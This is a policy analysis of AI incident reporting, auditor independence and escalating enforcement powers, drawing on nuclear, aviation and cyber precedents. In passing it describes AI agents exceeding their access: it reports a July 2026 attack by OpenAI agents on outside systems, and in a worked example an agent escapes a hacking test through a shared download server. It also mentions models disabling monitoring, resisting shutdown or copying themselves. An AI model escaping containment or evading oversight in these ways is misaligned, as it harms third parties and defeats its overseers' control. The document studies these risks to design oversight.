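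A shorter deadline could leave Cal OES knowing less. A developer with 15 days can investigate before it files, while one with 48 hours may know only that something went wrong, and SB 53 doesn't require it to send more information later. Nuclear regulation addresses this problem by requiring two reports. Plant operators must call the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within one, four or eight hours, depending on the type of event, and for many events they must also file a written report on the cause and the corrective action within 60 days. California should pair the 48-hour notice with a compulsory second report, as the European Code of Practice already does.

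### From receipt to a written answer

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive requires authorities to acknowledge a report within seven days and to give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases. The acknowledgement fixes the date from which later deadlines run. It can also confirm that someone has opened the file, if the office waits until then to send it. If NHTSA had acknowledged reports this way, it might have noticed much sooner that its software couldn't process GM's Word documents.

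Next, the office has to decide which reports need attention first. In the Carnegie Endowment's November report, Ziosi and others list triage among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. They also say the state needs to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. A short, plain statement may not contain what a reader needs to rank the report.

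Written criteria could look something like this:

| Level | Example | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | An agent is still active on outside systems, or someone has copied model weights | Call the developer the same day; alert the Attorney General and anyone at risk |
| Serious | A model disabled its monitoring or broke into another company, and the developer has stopped it | Send written questions within a week |
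| Routine | A safeguard failed, but a second one stopped the model inside the test environment | Read within a month; compare with earlier reports |

The third column matters most, because without a required response, an "urgent" label could mean as little as NHTSA's "red" did. To prevent that, the rules should require that any report go automatically to a senior official if the responsible employee misses the deadline. The criteria should also specify who reads each kind of report, so that one about a pathogen reaches a biologist.

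Reviewers also need a right to ask questions. The federal Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 provides a model. If CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, has reason to believe that a company failed to report an incident, it can ask for information and, if it gets no adequate reply within 72 hours, issue a subpoena. Cal OES would need this power for incomplete reports as well as missing ones. With it, Cal OES could have asked after the July attack when OpenAI first saw irregular activity and requested the logs from that date. Nobody outside the company could press it for these details until the Attorney General issued a subpoena in September.

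The review should end in a written decision. Federal transport law contains a useful precedent, though the duty falls on the recipient of a recommendation rather than the recipient of an incident report. The NTSB investigates accidents but can't order changes. When it sends a safety recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, the Secretary must reply in writing within 90 days and say whether the department will adopt all of it, part of it or none. The reply, which is public, must include a timetable for anything the department adopts and detailed reasons for anything it refuses.

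Like the NTSB, Cal OES may learn what went wrong but cannot order a correction. A California version of the rule would let Cal OES send findings to the Attorney General, or to whichever body receives the new shutdown power, and require the recipient to give a reasoned answer. It could impose the same duty on the developer. Ninety days seems a reasonable deadline for answering a recommendation about testing practices across the industry, but an answer about a dangerous model already in use should come within days.

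A duty to answer safety recommendations is weaker than a duty to carry them out. The NTSB first called for technology that automatically stops trains before a collision around 1970. Congress didn't require it on major lines until 2008, after a crash in Los Angeles killed 25 people, and railroads finished installing it in 2020. Decades of written replies didn't get the technology installed, but they left a public record of who had refused and why, which helped anyone who wanted Congress to step in.

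Agencies also miss deadlines for answers. Anyone can petition NHTSA to investigate a defect, and by law the agency must grant or deny the petition within 120 days and publish its reasons for a denial. NHTSA took about two years to deny a 2019 petition about Tesla batteries. But a petitioner can at least go to court with a missed deadline, which is much stronger evidence than a complaint that the agency read something carelessly.

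The written decision should at least record what happened, what evidence the reviewer checked beyond the developer's own account, and what the office decided and why. The office should also have to issue one when it decides that a widely known event didn't need a report. A written decision on the July attack would have had to address the deception clause, and an outsider could then have challenged the reasoning.

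Finally, California should publish a count of the incident reports it handles. The 2022 cyber law requires CISA to issue quarterly public reports with anonymized findings from the incidents companies report. California could publish the number of filings it has received, reviewed, closed and forwarded, along with the age of the oldest open case. If it had received 30 filings and reviewed 24, the public would know that six had not been reviewed. SB 53's annual report would cover only the 24. A count reveals no trade secrets, even when there are only a few developers.

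Officials who know that the public is counting closed cases may close them too quickly. The State Auditor, who can examine confidential records, could read a random sample of closed files each year and report how many needed more work.

Without a new law, Cal OES could add the date of discovery to its form, acknowledge filings, adopt written criteria for its own staff and release counts. It would need the Legislature to widen the duty to report, shorten the deadline or make developers answer questions. New York's office could do more on its own because it has rulemaking power.

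### Who checks the developer's account

A reviewer working from reports can ask questions but can't easily test a frontier model. California's plan relies on private organizations for testing, and the state passed two laws about them in September. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, creates a register of auditors who check whether AI systems comply with state law, and sets standards for their independence and integrity. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) explains that SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, covers the independent verification organizations, which assess safety and risk more broadly. In his order, Newsom told agencies to put both laws into effect faster.

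A California Assembly analysis of an earlier version of the verification scheme describes two sets of standards, a minimum one for legal compliance and an advanced one for systems that substantially exceed the minimum. Ordinary auditors would check the minimum, while verification organizations would be "super-auditors" able to judge the advanced level. Under that version, a new commission would write the standards.

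SB 813 is voluntary, as the title of Telecompaper's *Californian law-makers back voluntary AI safety framework with third-party checks* indicates. A voluntary check attracts the developers most confident of passing. Companies with something to hide can decline, and the public may not be able to tell them from companies that object only to the cost. Under the November report's proposal, independent testing would be compulsory at every stage of training, development and deployment.

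When SB 53 still included compulsory audits, it delayed them until 2030, and a California Assembly analysis from July 2025 links the delay to how young the auditing industry was. The industry is still small, but delaying the requirement also slows its growth, because few firms will train specialists for audits that nobody has to buy. A compulsory scheme could begin with the largest developers and a narrow set of tests, then expand as more qualified people become available.

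Keeping auditors independent is a harder problem. At a California Senate hearing in October, Rif Saurous of METR, the nonprofit that investigated the July attack, said that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them. He was describing a conflict of interest at one of the organizations the public relies on most.

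Changing who pays wouldn't remove that pressure. METR says it doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access and computing credits. But it still needs the companies' permission to see their models. If a developer can withdraw that permission, a verifier has a reason to be lenient even if the state funds it entirely. The most important reform for a group like METR is therefore a legal right of access that doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill.

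How much access the verifier gets also matters. METR had only "limited access" to information about OpenAI's o3 model, which made its evaluation results hard to interpret, according to TechRepublic's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say*. A useful right of access would cover the version of the model without its safety filters, internal test results, monitoring logs and the staff who can explain them. It would also let the verifier choose the questions, which Illinois' audit law largely sets in advance.

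Developers reasonably worry that a verifier with broad access to an unreleased model gives thieves another target, and that a small nonprofit may have weaker defenses than a large AI company. Verifiers could work on the developer's premises and leave the weights there, though this would be inconvenient. The developer would also still control the equipment, so the state should be able to send a technician to confirm that the model being tested is the one in use.

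Payment is a known problem for verifiers that do charge fees. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, earned about $52 million from the company in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a public board that registers auditors of listed companies, inspects their work and can discipline them. The November report proposes a similar licensing system, in which the state could revoke the license of a verifier that lacked independence or expertise.

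But the power to revoke a verifier's license does little if officials are afraid to use it. If only three organizations could test a model for dangerous biological knowledge, revoking one license would remove a third of the state's capacity for those tests. Smaller penalties, such as repeating an audit at the verifier's expense, would be easier to use.

The report recommends only that California "consider" having the state choose the verifier for each developer, but the Gujarat experiment suggests that a stronger recommendation is justified. Under the report's plan, developers would still pay auditors' fees, plus a surcharge to fund CalCompute, the state's public computing project. The surcharge would slightly widen the price gap between a thorough audit and a superficial one. At 10%, for instance, it would add $500,000 to a $5 million audit but only $50,000 to a $500,000 one. A flat annual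 charge on each developer, paid into a common fund, would avoid this added incentive to buy a superficial audit and would let the state set the verifier's fee.

Random assignment would need limits in such a specialized field. A cybersecurity firm shouldn't test for biological risk, and a developer should be able to object to a verifier that also advises its competitor. The state could choose verifiers at random from the organizations qualified for each type of test and change the assignment every few years.

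Somebody in government also has to receive the findings. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to keep an unredacted copy of each audit report and give the Attorney General access on request. Illinois gives its officials only the redacted version. A stronger rule would require the verifier to send its full findings to the state and the developer at the same time. The developer could dispute the findings but couldn't negotiate their wording before the state saw them. The state would have the same duty to review and answer these findings as it has for incident reports, because without that duty they could go unread too.

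### Whether the state has enough staff

Extra duties won't help an office that can't read the filings it already gets, and a deadline could make things worse if it forced officials to skim. But the work looks manageable for frontier AI, even with incident reports added to the 40 internal-use summaries that ten large developers would together send each year. For example, developers of all sizes might send 36 incident reports, 12 of which would need detailed checks.

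| Task | Number | Hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read and assess internal-use summaries | 40 | 40 | 1,600 |
| First reading of incident reports by two people | 36 | 4 | 144 |
| Detailed checks | 12 | 40 | 480 |
| Full investigations | 3 | 400 | 1,200 |
| Written decisions | 36 | 6 | 216 |
| **Total** | | | **3,640** |

At 1,800 working hours a year, this work would take about two people. The 400 hours for an investigation is the least certain figure. The July attack involved 17,600 recorded actions, and an investigator who spent one minute on each would need 293 hours just to read them. If a full investigation took 2,000 hours, the office would need nearly five people.

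If a much wider reporting rule led to 360 incident reports and ten times as many checks, investigations and decisions as in the original estimate, the total work would rise to 22,000 hours, or about 12 people. At $300,000 a year each, including overheads, they would cost the state about $3.7 million a year. Ten developers that qualify as large have a combined revenue of at least $5 billion, so a fee covering the whole cost would take less than 0.1% of it. New York and Illinois already charge developers for administration.

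One advantage of Cal OES is that its State Warning Center operates around the clock, so someone could take an urgent call at night and wake a specialist. The state wouldn't need to staff a separate AI desk at all hours.

Recruiting specialists will be harder than funding their positions. Since working on the Carnegie report, one contributor has joined Cal OES, but another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has joined Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI. Both companies can pay far more than a state agency. California could borrow experts from universities for a year or two, but it would need rules about what they could do afterward. An official who hopes to join a developer next year may also be under soft pressure.

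The objection is therefore strongest against a law that creates duties without providing money or hiring powers, but it is a weak argument against requiring someone to read 40 summaries a year.

### Whether follow-up questions discourage candor

If every honest report leads to a subpoena, developers will write shorter reports and engineers will put less in writing. Aviation faced this problem too. In December 1974 a TWA jet hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain about six weeks earlier after misunderstanding the same kind of instruction. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

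The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a program to collect reports of near misses in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses. NASA took over collecting the reports the following year because it had aviation expertise and no power to punish anyone. It still collects them through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Two analysts screen each report within three working days. They can call the pilot with questions before they remove the identifying details and return the part of the form with the pilot's name on it. NASA publishes the anonymous version and sends warnings about urgent hazards.

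FAA rules bar the agency from using these reports in enforcement, unless they concern accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, a pilot who reported it within ten days can usually still avoid a penalty, but only if it was accidental and the pilot has had no other violation in the past five years.

NASA's analysts ask follow-up questions and pilots keep reporting, so questions alone don't seem to stop them from being candid. Pilots care about how their answers can be used. California could copy part of this approach by protecting a developer from penalties for a near miss that it reported promptly and fully, while keeping the penalties for injuries, deliberate violations, false statements and concealment. The 2022 cyber law also keeps the report out of most court cases, but investigators can still find the underlying facts by other means.

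The analogy has two weaknesses. Removing names from reports protects pilots because there are hundreds of thousands of them, but it does little for AI developers because there are so few that each would be easy to identify. The aviation system is also voluntary and collects accounts from individuals, who often have less to lose from a report than a company with billions of dollars at stake. An AI developer could use a promise of confidentiality to hide an embarrassing failure from the public.

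The best design would probably handle reports of serious events and near misses separately, as aviation does. Developers would have to report serious events to an office that could refer them for enforcement. A separate body with no enforcement role would take confidential accounts of near misses from individual engineers and publish the lessons. An engineer at Anthropic could then learn how an agent at OpenAI got around a safeguard without waiting for either company to announce it.

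### Whether review looks like approval

A developer could present a letter from Cal OES as approval, as Madoff did with the SEC's examinations. The developer might also tell a jury that the state read its report and raised no objection, which could make it harder for victims to win damages.

Congress anticipated part of this in 1934, when it passed the Securities Exchange Act. Under Section 26, the SEC's action or failure to act on a filing is not a finding that the filing is accurate, and it is illegal to tell investors otherwise. Under a comparable FDA rule, a manufacturer mislabels a medical device if it implies that completing the agency's shorter premarket review amounts to official approval. California could add a similar disclaimer to SB 53 and print it on every decision.

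A disclaimer has limits. Section 26 was in force throughout Madoff's fraud, yet he could still reassure people by truthfully saying that examiners had visited. A written decision listing what the reviewer did and did not check would be harder to exploit, at least if the public could read a version of it. For example, a developer would struggle to present a review as an endorsement if the decision said that the office had read the developer's two-page summary and run no tests.

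The effect on lawsuits would depend mostly on the statute. American courts generally treat compliance with a safety rule as evidence that a company took care, but not as conclusive proof. Two Supreme Court cases about medical devices show that the depth of review can matter when Congress has limited state lawsuits. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court let a patient sue over a pacemaker part that had gone through the FDA's shorter review, which averaged 20 hours. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it blocked a suit over a catheter that had passed full approval, which averaged 1,200 hours and imposed specific federal requirements on the device. Both decisions interpret a federal law that doesn't apply to AI, but they suggest that a judge would give little weight to a short reading of an incident report.

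Verification is more likely to weaken liability, because it is more thorough and developers want something in return for it. An early version of SB 813 would have given developers with a private certificate a defense against some injury claims. That might have attracted more developers to a voluntary scheme, but it would also have made a lenient verifier very valuable to its clients. If verification becomes compulsory, the state no longer needs to offer that defense, and lawmakers could state explicitly that neither a state review nor a verifier's report limits anyone's right to sue.

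## Adding escalation and enforcement powers

Even if a reviewer at Cal OES read an incident report, questioned the developer and concluded in writing that its test environment was unsafe, the developer could leave it unchanged. Only a court can currently order a developer in California to change how it tests its models, and only after someone sues. State and federal lawmakers are considering faster powers, most of them emergency orders to shut down a model. Few incidents will justify a shutdown, so a regulator also needs milder powers and rules for moving from one power to the next.

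### Automatic triggers and official discretion

A law can require the regulator to take a set action when a specified event occurs, or it can give an official the power to act at their own discretion.

Discretion lets officials deal with events that nobody foresaw when the law was written, but it also lets them do nothing. NHTSA's managers could have investigated GM's air bags in 2007, and the SEC could have asked the clearing house for Madoff's records, but neither did. An official deciding whether to stop a popular AI product has a further reason to wait, because everyone will know who gave a mistaken order, whereas a danger the official ignored may never materialize.

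Automatic triggers make it harder to do nothing, but companies can learn to stay just below them. In Gujarat, for example, auditors reported pollution slightly under the legal limit. A trigger can also go off over something trivial. And if filing a report automatically brought a penalty, developers would file fewer reports.

A trigger can also favor the developer. Under the American AI Security Act, a House bill introduced in November 2026, the National Security Agency would have 30 days to evaluate a powerful model before its release, and could take 30 more. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the developer could release the model if the government missed its deadline. This protects companies from indefinite delay, but an understaffed agency would let models through without examining them.

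Automatic triggers suit milder steps, such as sending questions, because a mistake there wastes a few hours of work. For an order that stops a model, a reasonable compromise is to leave the decision to an official but require them to make it by a deadline and give written reasons, even if they decide to do nothing.

### Two ladders already in federal law

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used a largely automatic system to oversee power reactors since 2000. Inspectors stationed at each plant look for problems, and the operator reports performance figures every quarter, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns. NRC staff give each finding and figure a color. For many technical findings, the color depends on how much the problem increased the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core. An increase of less than one in a million is green, one in a million to one in 100,000 is white,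 one in 100,000 to one in 10,000 is yellow, and anything larger is red.

The colors place the plant in a column of a table called the Action Matrix, which determines the NRC's response.

| Column | What puts a plant there | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only green results | Routine inspections |
| 2 | One or two white results | Extra inspection of the cause and the operator's fix |
| 3 | One yellow result, or three white ones in the same area of safety | Broader inspection; senior officials meet the company |
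| 4 | One red result, several yellow ones, or repeated serious problems | Large team inspection; improvement plan, often backed by a formal letter or order |
| 5 | Unacceptable performance overall | Order to change, suspend or end operations |

An operator can contest a color before it becomes final. NRC staff can depart from the table in unusual cases if the agency's most senior staff official approves. The thresholds have changed. For example, two white results in one area used to be enough for column 3. In May 2025, the president ordered the NRC to revise its oversight process again.

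In March 2013 a crane collapsed at Arkansas Nuclear One, killing a worker and cutting off one reactor's outside power supply. The NRC settled on yellow findings for the accident in June 2014, added another for poor flood protection in January 2015, and moved the plant to column 4 that March. The plant returned to routine inspections in 2018, after its owner carried out a long improvement plan. Once the colors were final, NRC managers couldn't quietly overlook them, as NHTSA's managers could with a "red" car defect. But the NRC took about 15 months to settle the first colors, which is too slow for AI models that developers replace often.

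AI regulators also lack anything like the NRC's estimates of core damage, so they couldn't assign colors in the same way. They could copy the simpler idea that a confirmed finding leads to a set response.

The federal cyber-incident law of 2022, known as CIRCIA, has a shorter escalation process that depends on how the company behaves. CISA first requests information from the company. After 72 hours, it can follow up with a subpoena, which only the agency's director can issue. If the company ignores the subpoena, the director can refer the matter to the Attorney General, who can ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena. A company that still refuses risks punishment for contempt of court.

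CIRCIA also gives companies a reason to answer early. Regulators generally can't base an enforcement action on what a company tells CISA in its report or in reply to the first request. If CISA has to use a subpoena, however, its director can pass the company's answers to prosecutors or other regulators when those answers suggest grounds for a case.

There is little evidence yet of how well this works, because companies have no duty to report until CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024, missed Congress's October 2025 deadline, and moved its target to May 2026. CISA can also use CIRCIA's escalation ladder only to obtain information, not to make a company fix anything.

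### California's proposed shutdown power

SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their own models. CSIS describes this as one of the bill's most controversial provisions, and its comparison of newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York, which ran up to June 2026, found nothing like it. The attack on Hugging Face came the next month, and by November California's Government Operations Agency was recommending a stronger measure that would let state officials order a shutdown themselves.

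California's proposed emergency orders would require compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that humans will lose control of a model, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by Turkey's Anadolu Agency. An order would take effect immediately, but the developer could challenge it in court and ask a judge to suspend it in the meantime. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed.

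The least-restrictive rule would matter in practice because a company may use the same model for a chatbot with millions of users and for an experiment that has gone wrong. Officials could stop the experiment and leave the chatbot running. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* mentions partial measures such as halting a training run, disabling autonomous agents or restricting access to a system.

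Developers would still have first responsibility for containing their models, and the state would step in if they couldn't or wouldn't act. Developers would have to prepare containment procedures with their cloud providers. According to Al Bayan, independent specialists would test these procedures periodically, partly to check that a model couldn't resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers.

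After each order, Cal OES would have to investigate, identify lessons and update the state's safety guidance. This would go well beyond its present duty to review, but it would not cover incidents that end before an official issues an order. The July attack was over before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, so Cal OES would not have had to investigate it. Lawmakers could easily fix this by requiring an investigation after any serious incident.

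*Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a Bureau of AI blog post for companies' risk officers, mainly objects that nobody has specified what evidence would count as an emergency. That is a fair criticism of a phrase like "compelling evidence", but the law could list facts that an official can check quickly, such as whether an agent is still active on somebody else's computers, whether the developer can stop it, and whether the model's weights have left the company.

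### The FRONTIER Act and other federal bills

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI accepted responsibility for the attack. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office sets out three tiers of developer, each with all the duties of the tier below it.

| Tier | Who qualifies | Main added duties |
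|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency reports; incident reports |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Published safety framework; yearly audit; registration; reports on catastrophic risk |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Continuous assessment by a licensed verification organization |

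The spending test would cover a company that invests heavily but sells little, which SB 53's $500 million revenue test can miss. However, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) lets regulators raise these thresholds but not lower them. If more efficient training methods produced a dangerous model with fewer operations, Congress would have to change the law to cover it.

The bill uses California's definition of a critical safety incident but drops the injury requirement for stolen weights and loss of control. The July attack would probably have counted, although the bill doesn't define "loss of control". Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. An online critique, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, notes that the Under Secretary would have to review the incident reports and the developers'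 reports on catastrophic risk. California, New York and Illinois don't require anyone to read the catastrophic risk reports.

The bill's strongest power is in Section 8, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and would expire after 45 days. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. A final order would require a written finding, expire after 90 days, and need a new finding for each renewal. The developer could demand a fast hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to the federal courts in Washington, D.C.

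Defying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day. But a company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day, so it could lose less by paying for a single continuing violation than by switching off its products. Criminal liability is probably the stronger deterrent. PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, a summary by a company that tracks legislation, lists the maximum penalty for a willful violation as a $1 million fine and ten years in prison.

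The bill provides few responses between its weakest and strongest. Developers would have to report an incident even if it hurt nobody, but an emergency order would require a danger on the same scale as SB 53's catastrophic risks. As introduced, the bill seems to give the Under Secretary no power to subpoena records. A verification organization that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary would only have to consider acting, and only very large developers would have to hire such an organization.

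Congress hasn't passed any of this. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced. It will expire when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless both houses pass it first, though its sponsors could reintroduce it. Trahan published a summary of a revised version on November 19. According to Bureau of AI, this version would create an Office of AI Security, widen incident reporting and add civil penalties for near misses. If a company could be fined for a near miss it reported, and not just for hiding one, the penalties would discourage the reports that regulators most need.

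A competing bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give shutdown powers to the Department of Homeland Security. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) puts the bill's penalties at up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order. Lieu introduced the bill two days after OpenAI's announcement, but it would probably not have covered the July attack, because it applies to systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing.

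Another proposal, the ROOT CAUSE Act, would create a board to investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI. The board would have no power to regulate or enforce, and a majority of its members would have to vote to open each investigation, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. Even if the board explained an incident well, other bodies would have to respond to it.

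The new Congress may be more eager to legislate, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that divided government will make the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Lau and colleagues put the Democrats' majorities at 259 or more seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted.

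### A ladder for AI incidents

The ladder below draws on CIRCIA for getting information, the Action Matrix for making sure that a finding leads to a response, and the FRONTIER Act for limiting an emergency order. The deadlines are suggestions that a state could change.

| Step | Trigger | Who decides | Deadline | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written questions | A serious report, or credible signs of an unreported incident | Reviewer; automatic for serious reports | Answer within 72 hours | Request for more time |
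| Compelled documents | No answer, or an inadequate one | Head of the office | 7 days | A court can narrow or cancel the demand |
| Independent inspection | Documents conflict with the developer's account, or can't show whether the failure could recur | Head of the office | Starts within 7 days | Objection to the inspector or scope, before a hearing officer |
| Corrective plan | A confirmed failure of a safeguard | Automatic | Plan within 14 days, with a date for each fix | Hearing officer, then a court |
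| Restriction on a model or activity | A missed date in the plan, or a real chance of serious harm before the fix | Agency director, with written findings | Expires after 45 days unless renewed | Hearing within 5 days, then a court |
| Shutdown order | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or loss of control that the developer can't or won't contain | Agency director, after technical advice | Immediate; expires after 7 days unless renewed on fresh findings | Hearing within 48 hours; a judge can suspend the order |
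| Penalty | Concealment, a false statement, or defiance of an earlier step | Attorney General sues; a court decides | Attorney General acts or gives written reasons within 90 days of a referral | Ordinary appeal |

Officials would normally start at the top of the table and move down if the developer didn't cooperate, as in Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid. They could skip steps when waiting would be dangerous. The penalty comes last because it punishes disobedience at any earlier step, and a company that cooperated throughout might never face it.

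The shutdown order expires much sooner than the FRONTIER Act's 45 days because a mistaken shutdown does much more damage. A restriction on one experiment can last longer and still do far less harm.

Existing laws contain very different parts of this ladder.

| Step | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written questions | No express power for Cal OES | Developers must name a contact, who has no express duty to answer | Only through the contents of disclosure statements | Yes |
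| Compelled documents | Attorney General, under general law | Attorney General, under general law | Attorney General, under general law | Yes, with fines for refusal |
| Independent inspection | No | No | Yearly audit from 2028, by an auditor the developer hires | Yes |
| Corrective plan | No | No | No | The Commission can make a developer's own commitments binding |
| Restriction | Only through a court | Only through a court | Only through a court | Yes |
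| Shutdown | Only through a court | Only through a court | Only through a court | Withdrawal or recall from the EU market |
| Penalty | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The three states have the last step but very few of the others. The European Commission has a version of every step, so the EU could improve its system mostly by adding deadlines and duties to decide.

### One break-in, day by day

Suppose a large developer is testing how well its model can hack. On day 1 an agent finds a way out of the test environment, enters a delivery company's computer system and copies some files. The delivery company notices strange logins on day 3 and blocks them without knowing who was responsible. On day 5 an engineer at the developer traces the activity to the test and stops it. The agent has not deceived the developer, and nobody is hurt.

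Under SB 53, the developer's lawyers would check the definition on day 5 and probably conclude that no report was due. The state took the same view of the much larger attack in July. The developer wouldn't have to give a 24-hour warning either, since nobody's life is at risk. SB 53 wouldn't require it to tell the delivery company, although other laws might if the files contained personal data.

A cautious developer might file a report anyway. If the incident did qualify, the 15-day deadline in the text reproduced by Counsel Stack would fall on day 20. Cal OES would then have to review a short description of the break-in, with no deadline. It could send the description to the Attorney General but couldn't demand the logs. The developer might also mention the test in its next quarterly summary, which no one is required to read.

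Any further action would depend on publicity and the Attorney General. Even if the developer admitted everything publicly on day 5, a state that moved as fast as California did against OpenAI would not issue a subpoena until day 76 or sue until day 123. Until then, the developer could keep running the same kind of test.

Now suppose California had the ladder, along with a wider definition of an incident and a 48-hour deadline.

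| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 5 | The developer stops the test and warns the delivery company |
| 7 | The developer files its report; a reviewer rates it serious |
| 8 | The reviewer asks when the first alert appeared and which other tests use the same network |
| 11 | The developer answers, but withholds its logs as trade secrets |
| 12 | The head of the office demands the logs |
| 19 | The logs arrive and show that the agent escaped through a server for downloading software, which four other tests also use |
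| 20 | The director bars hacking tests that use that server and requires a corrective plan |
| 27 | An independent inspector starts work at the company |
| 34 | The developer submits its plan and promises to close the route by day 48 |
| 50 | The inspector tries to get out by the same route and fails |
| 51 | The director lifts the restriction and publishes an anonymized warning for other developers |

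On day 20 the director skips ahead to a restriction because another agent could escape the same way that night. The restriction lasts 31 days and affects one kind of test, and the company's products stay online throughout. The developer faces no penalty because it reported on time and told the truth.

If the agent had still been moving between outside systems on day 5 and the developer couldn't stop it, the office would have called at once and might have ordered a shutdown within hours. If the developer had hidden the break-in and a journalist had found it three months later, the state would have immediately compelled the developer to hand over the documents, and the Attorney General would have had a strong case for a penalty.

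The ladder comes too late to help the delivery company, whose files were gone by day 3, but it could prevent a second break-in through the same server, or a similar one at another developer that read the warning. This depends on someone at the office understanding the logs. An official who didn't see why the download server mattered could follow every step on schedule and still miss the problem.

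### The case against giving officials these powers

Officials will sometimes be wrong. They may have to act on a few pages of logs that experts interpret differently, and shutting down a major AI model could disrupt hospitals, banks and software companies that use it. A simple calculation suggests how strong the evidence ought to be. If p is the chance of a catastrophe without the order, e the chance that the order prevents it, L the loss from the catastrophe and C the cost of the order, then the order is worth giving when

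p × e × L > C

The smallest amount of property damage that California would count as catastrophic is $1 billion. Suppose an order has a 50% chance of preventing a loss of that size. Switching off all the products of the company with $20 billion in revenue for a day would cost it about $55 million in sales, so p would have to exceed 11% to justify the order. If stopping one internal test costs $100,000 a day, p only has to exceed 1 in 5,000 to justify a one-day stop.

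A 45-day shutdown of that company would cost about $2.5 billion in sales, more than the loss it was meant to prevent. Such an order would make sense only against a much larger danger. These figures leave out deaths, which would justify acting on weaker evidence, and harm to customers, which would justify more caution. But the best argument for having the middle steps is that a shutdown costs so much more than a narrow restriction that the two shouldn't require the same standard of proof.

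American law has long allowed immediate orders in emergencies if a hearing follows quickly, despite the related complaint that such orders punish a company before anyone has heard its side. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that required federal inspectors to halt mining at once if it posed an imminent danger to the public. The Court relied partly on the mine owner's right to a prompt hearing afterward. Unlike mine inspectors, AI regulators have few established safety rules to work from, so an AI developer should get its hearing within days, and the state should have to prove its case there.

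Document requests and inspections could expose trade secrets, since a developer's logs may reveal how it trains its models. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court allowed the government to require secret test data from a company that wanted to sell a pesticide. It also held that the government might owe compensation if it disclosed data after promising confidentiality. An AI regulator could reduce the risk by examining the most sensitive material at the company and keeping no copies. If a developer refused access altogether, the regulator would have to rely on the claims that inspection is meant to check.

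Some firms may threaten to leave. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company might stop operating in Europe if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, but he withdrew the remark within days. Moving its headquarters out of California would do little to help a developer avoid the state's rules, because it would still want customers in a state with about 39 million people, and California could regulate what it sold there.

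Developers can move internal tests out of a state more easily than they can move their customers. California could probably restrict the sale of a dangerous model to Californians, but it would have more trouble stopping an experiment in a Texas data center, and most of the break-ins of 2026 began in experiments. The argument that developers would relocate is therefore fairly strong against a state power over testing, though it is weak against California's reporting rules. A federal law, or similar powers in several large states, would work better than a power in California alone.

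Federal law could also remove the state's powers. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would block new state obligations on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The summary by Rep. Trahan's office names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. A state shutdown power is not among the blocked obligations, so California might keep its power to stop a model but lose the reports it would use to decide when to do so, unless a court decided that the federal system displaced both.

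Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the revised version would let stronger state laws survive, though Trahan had not released its full text by late November. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, the trade group in that article, wants a single national standard and estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions. It also covers state AI laws of every kind, so it is little help in judging the cost of a ladder that might apply to ten companies.

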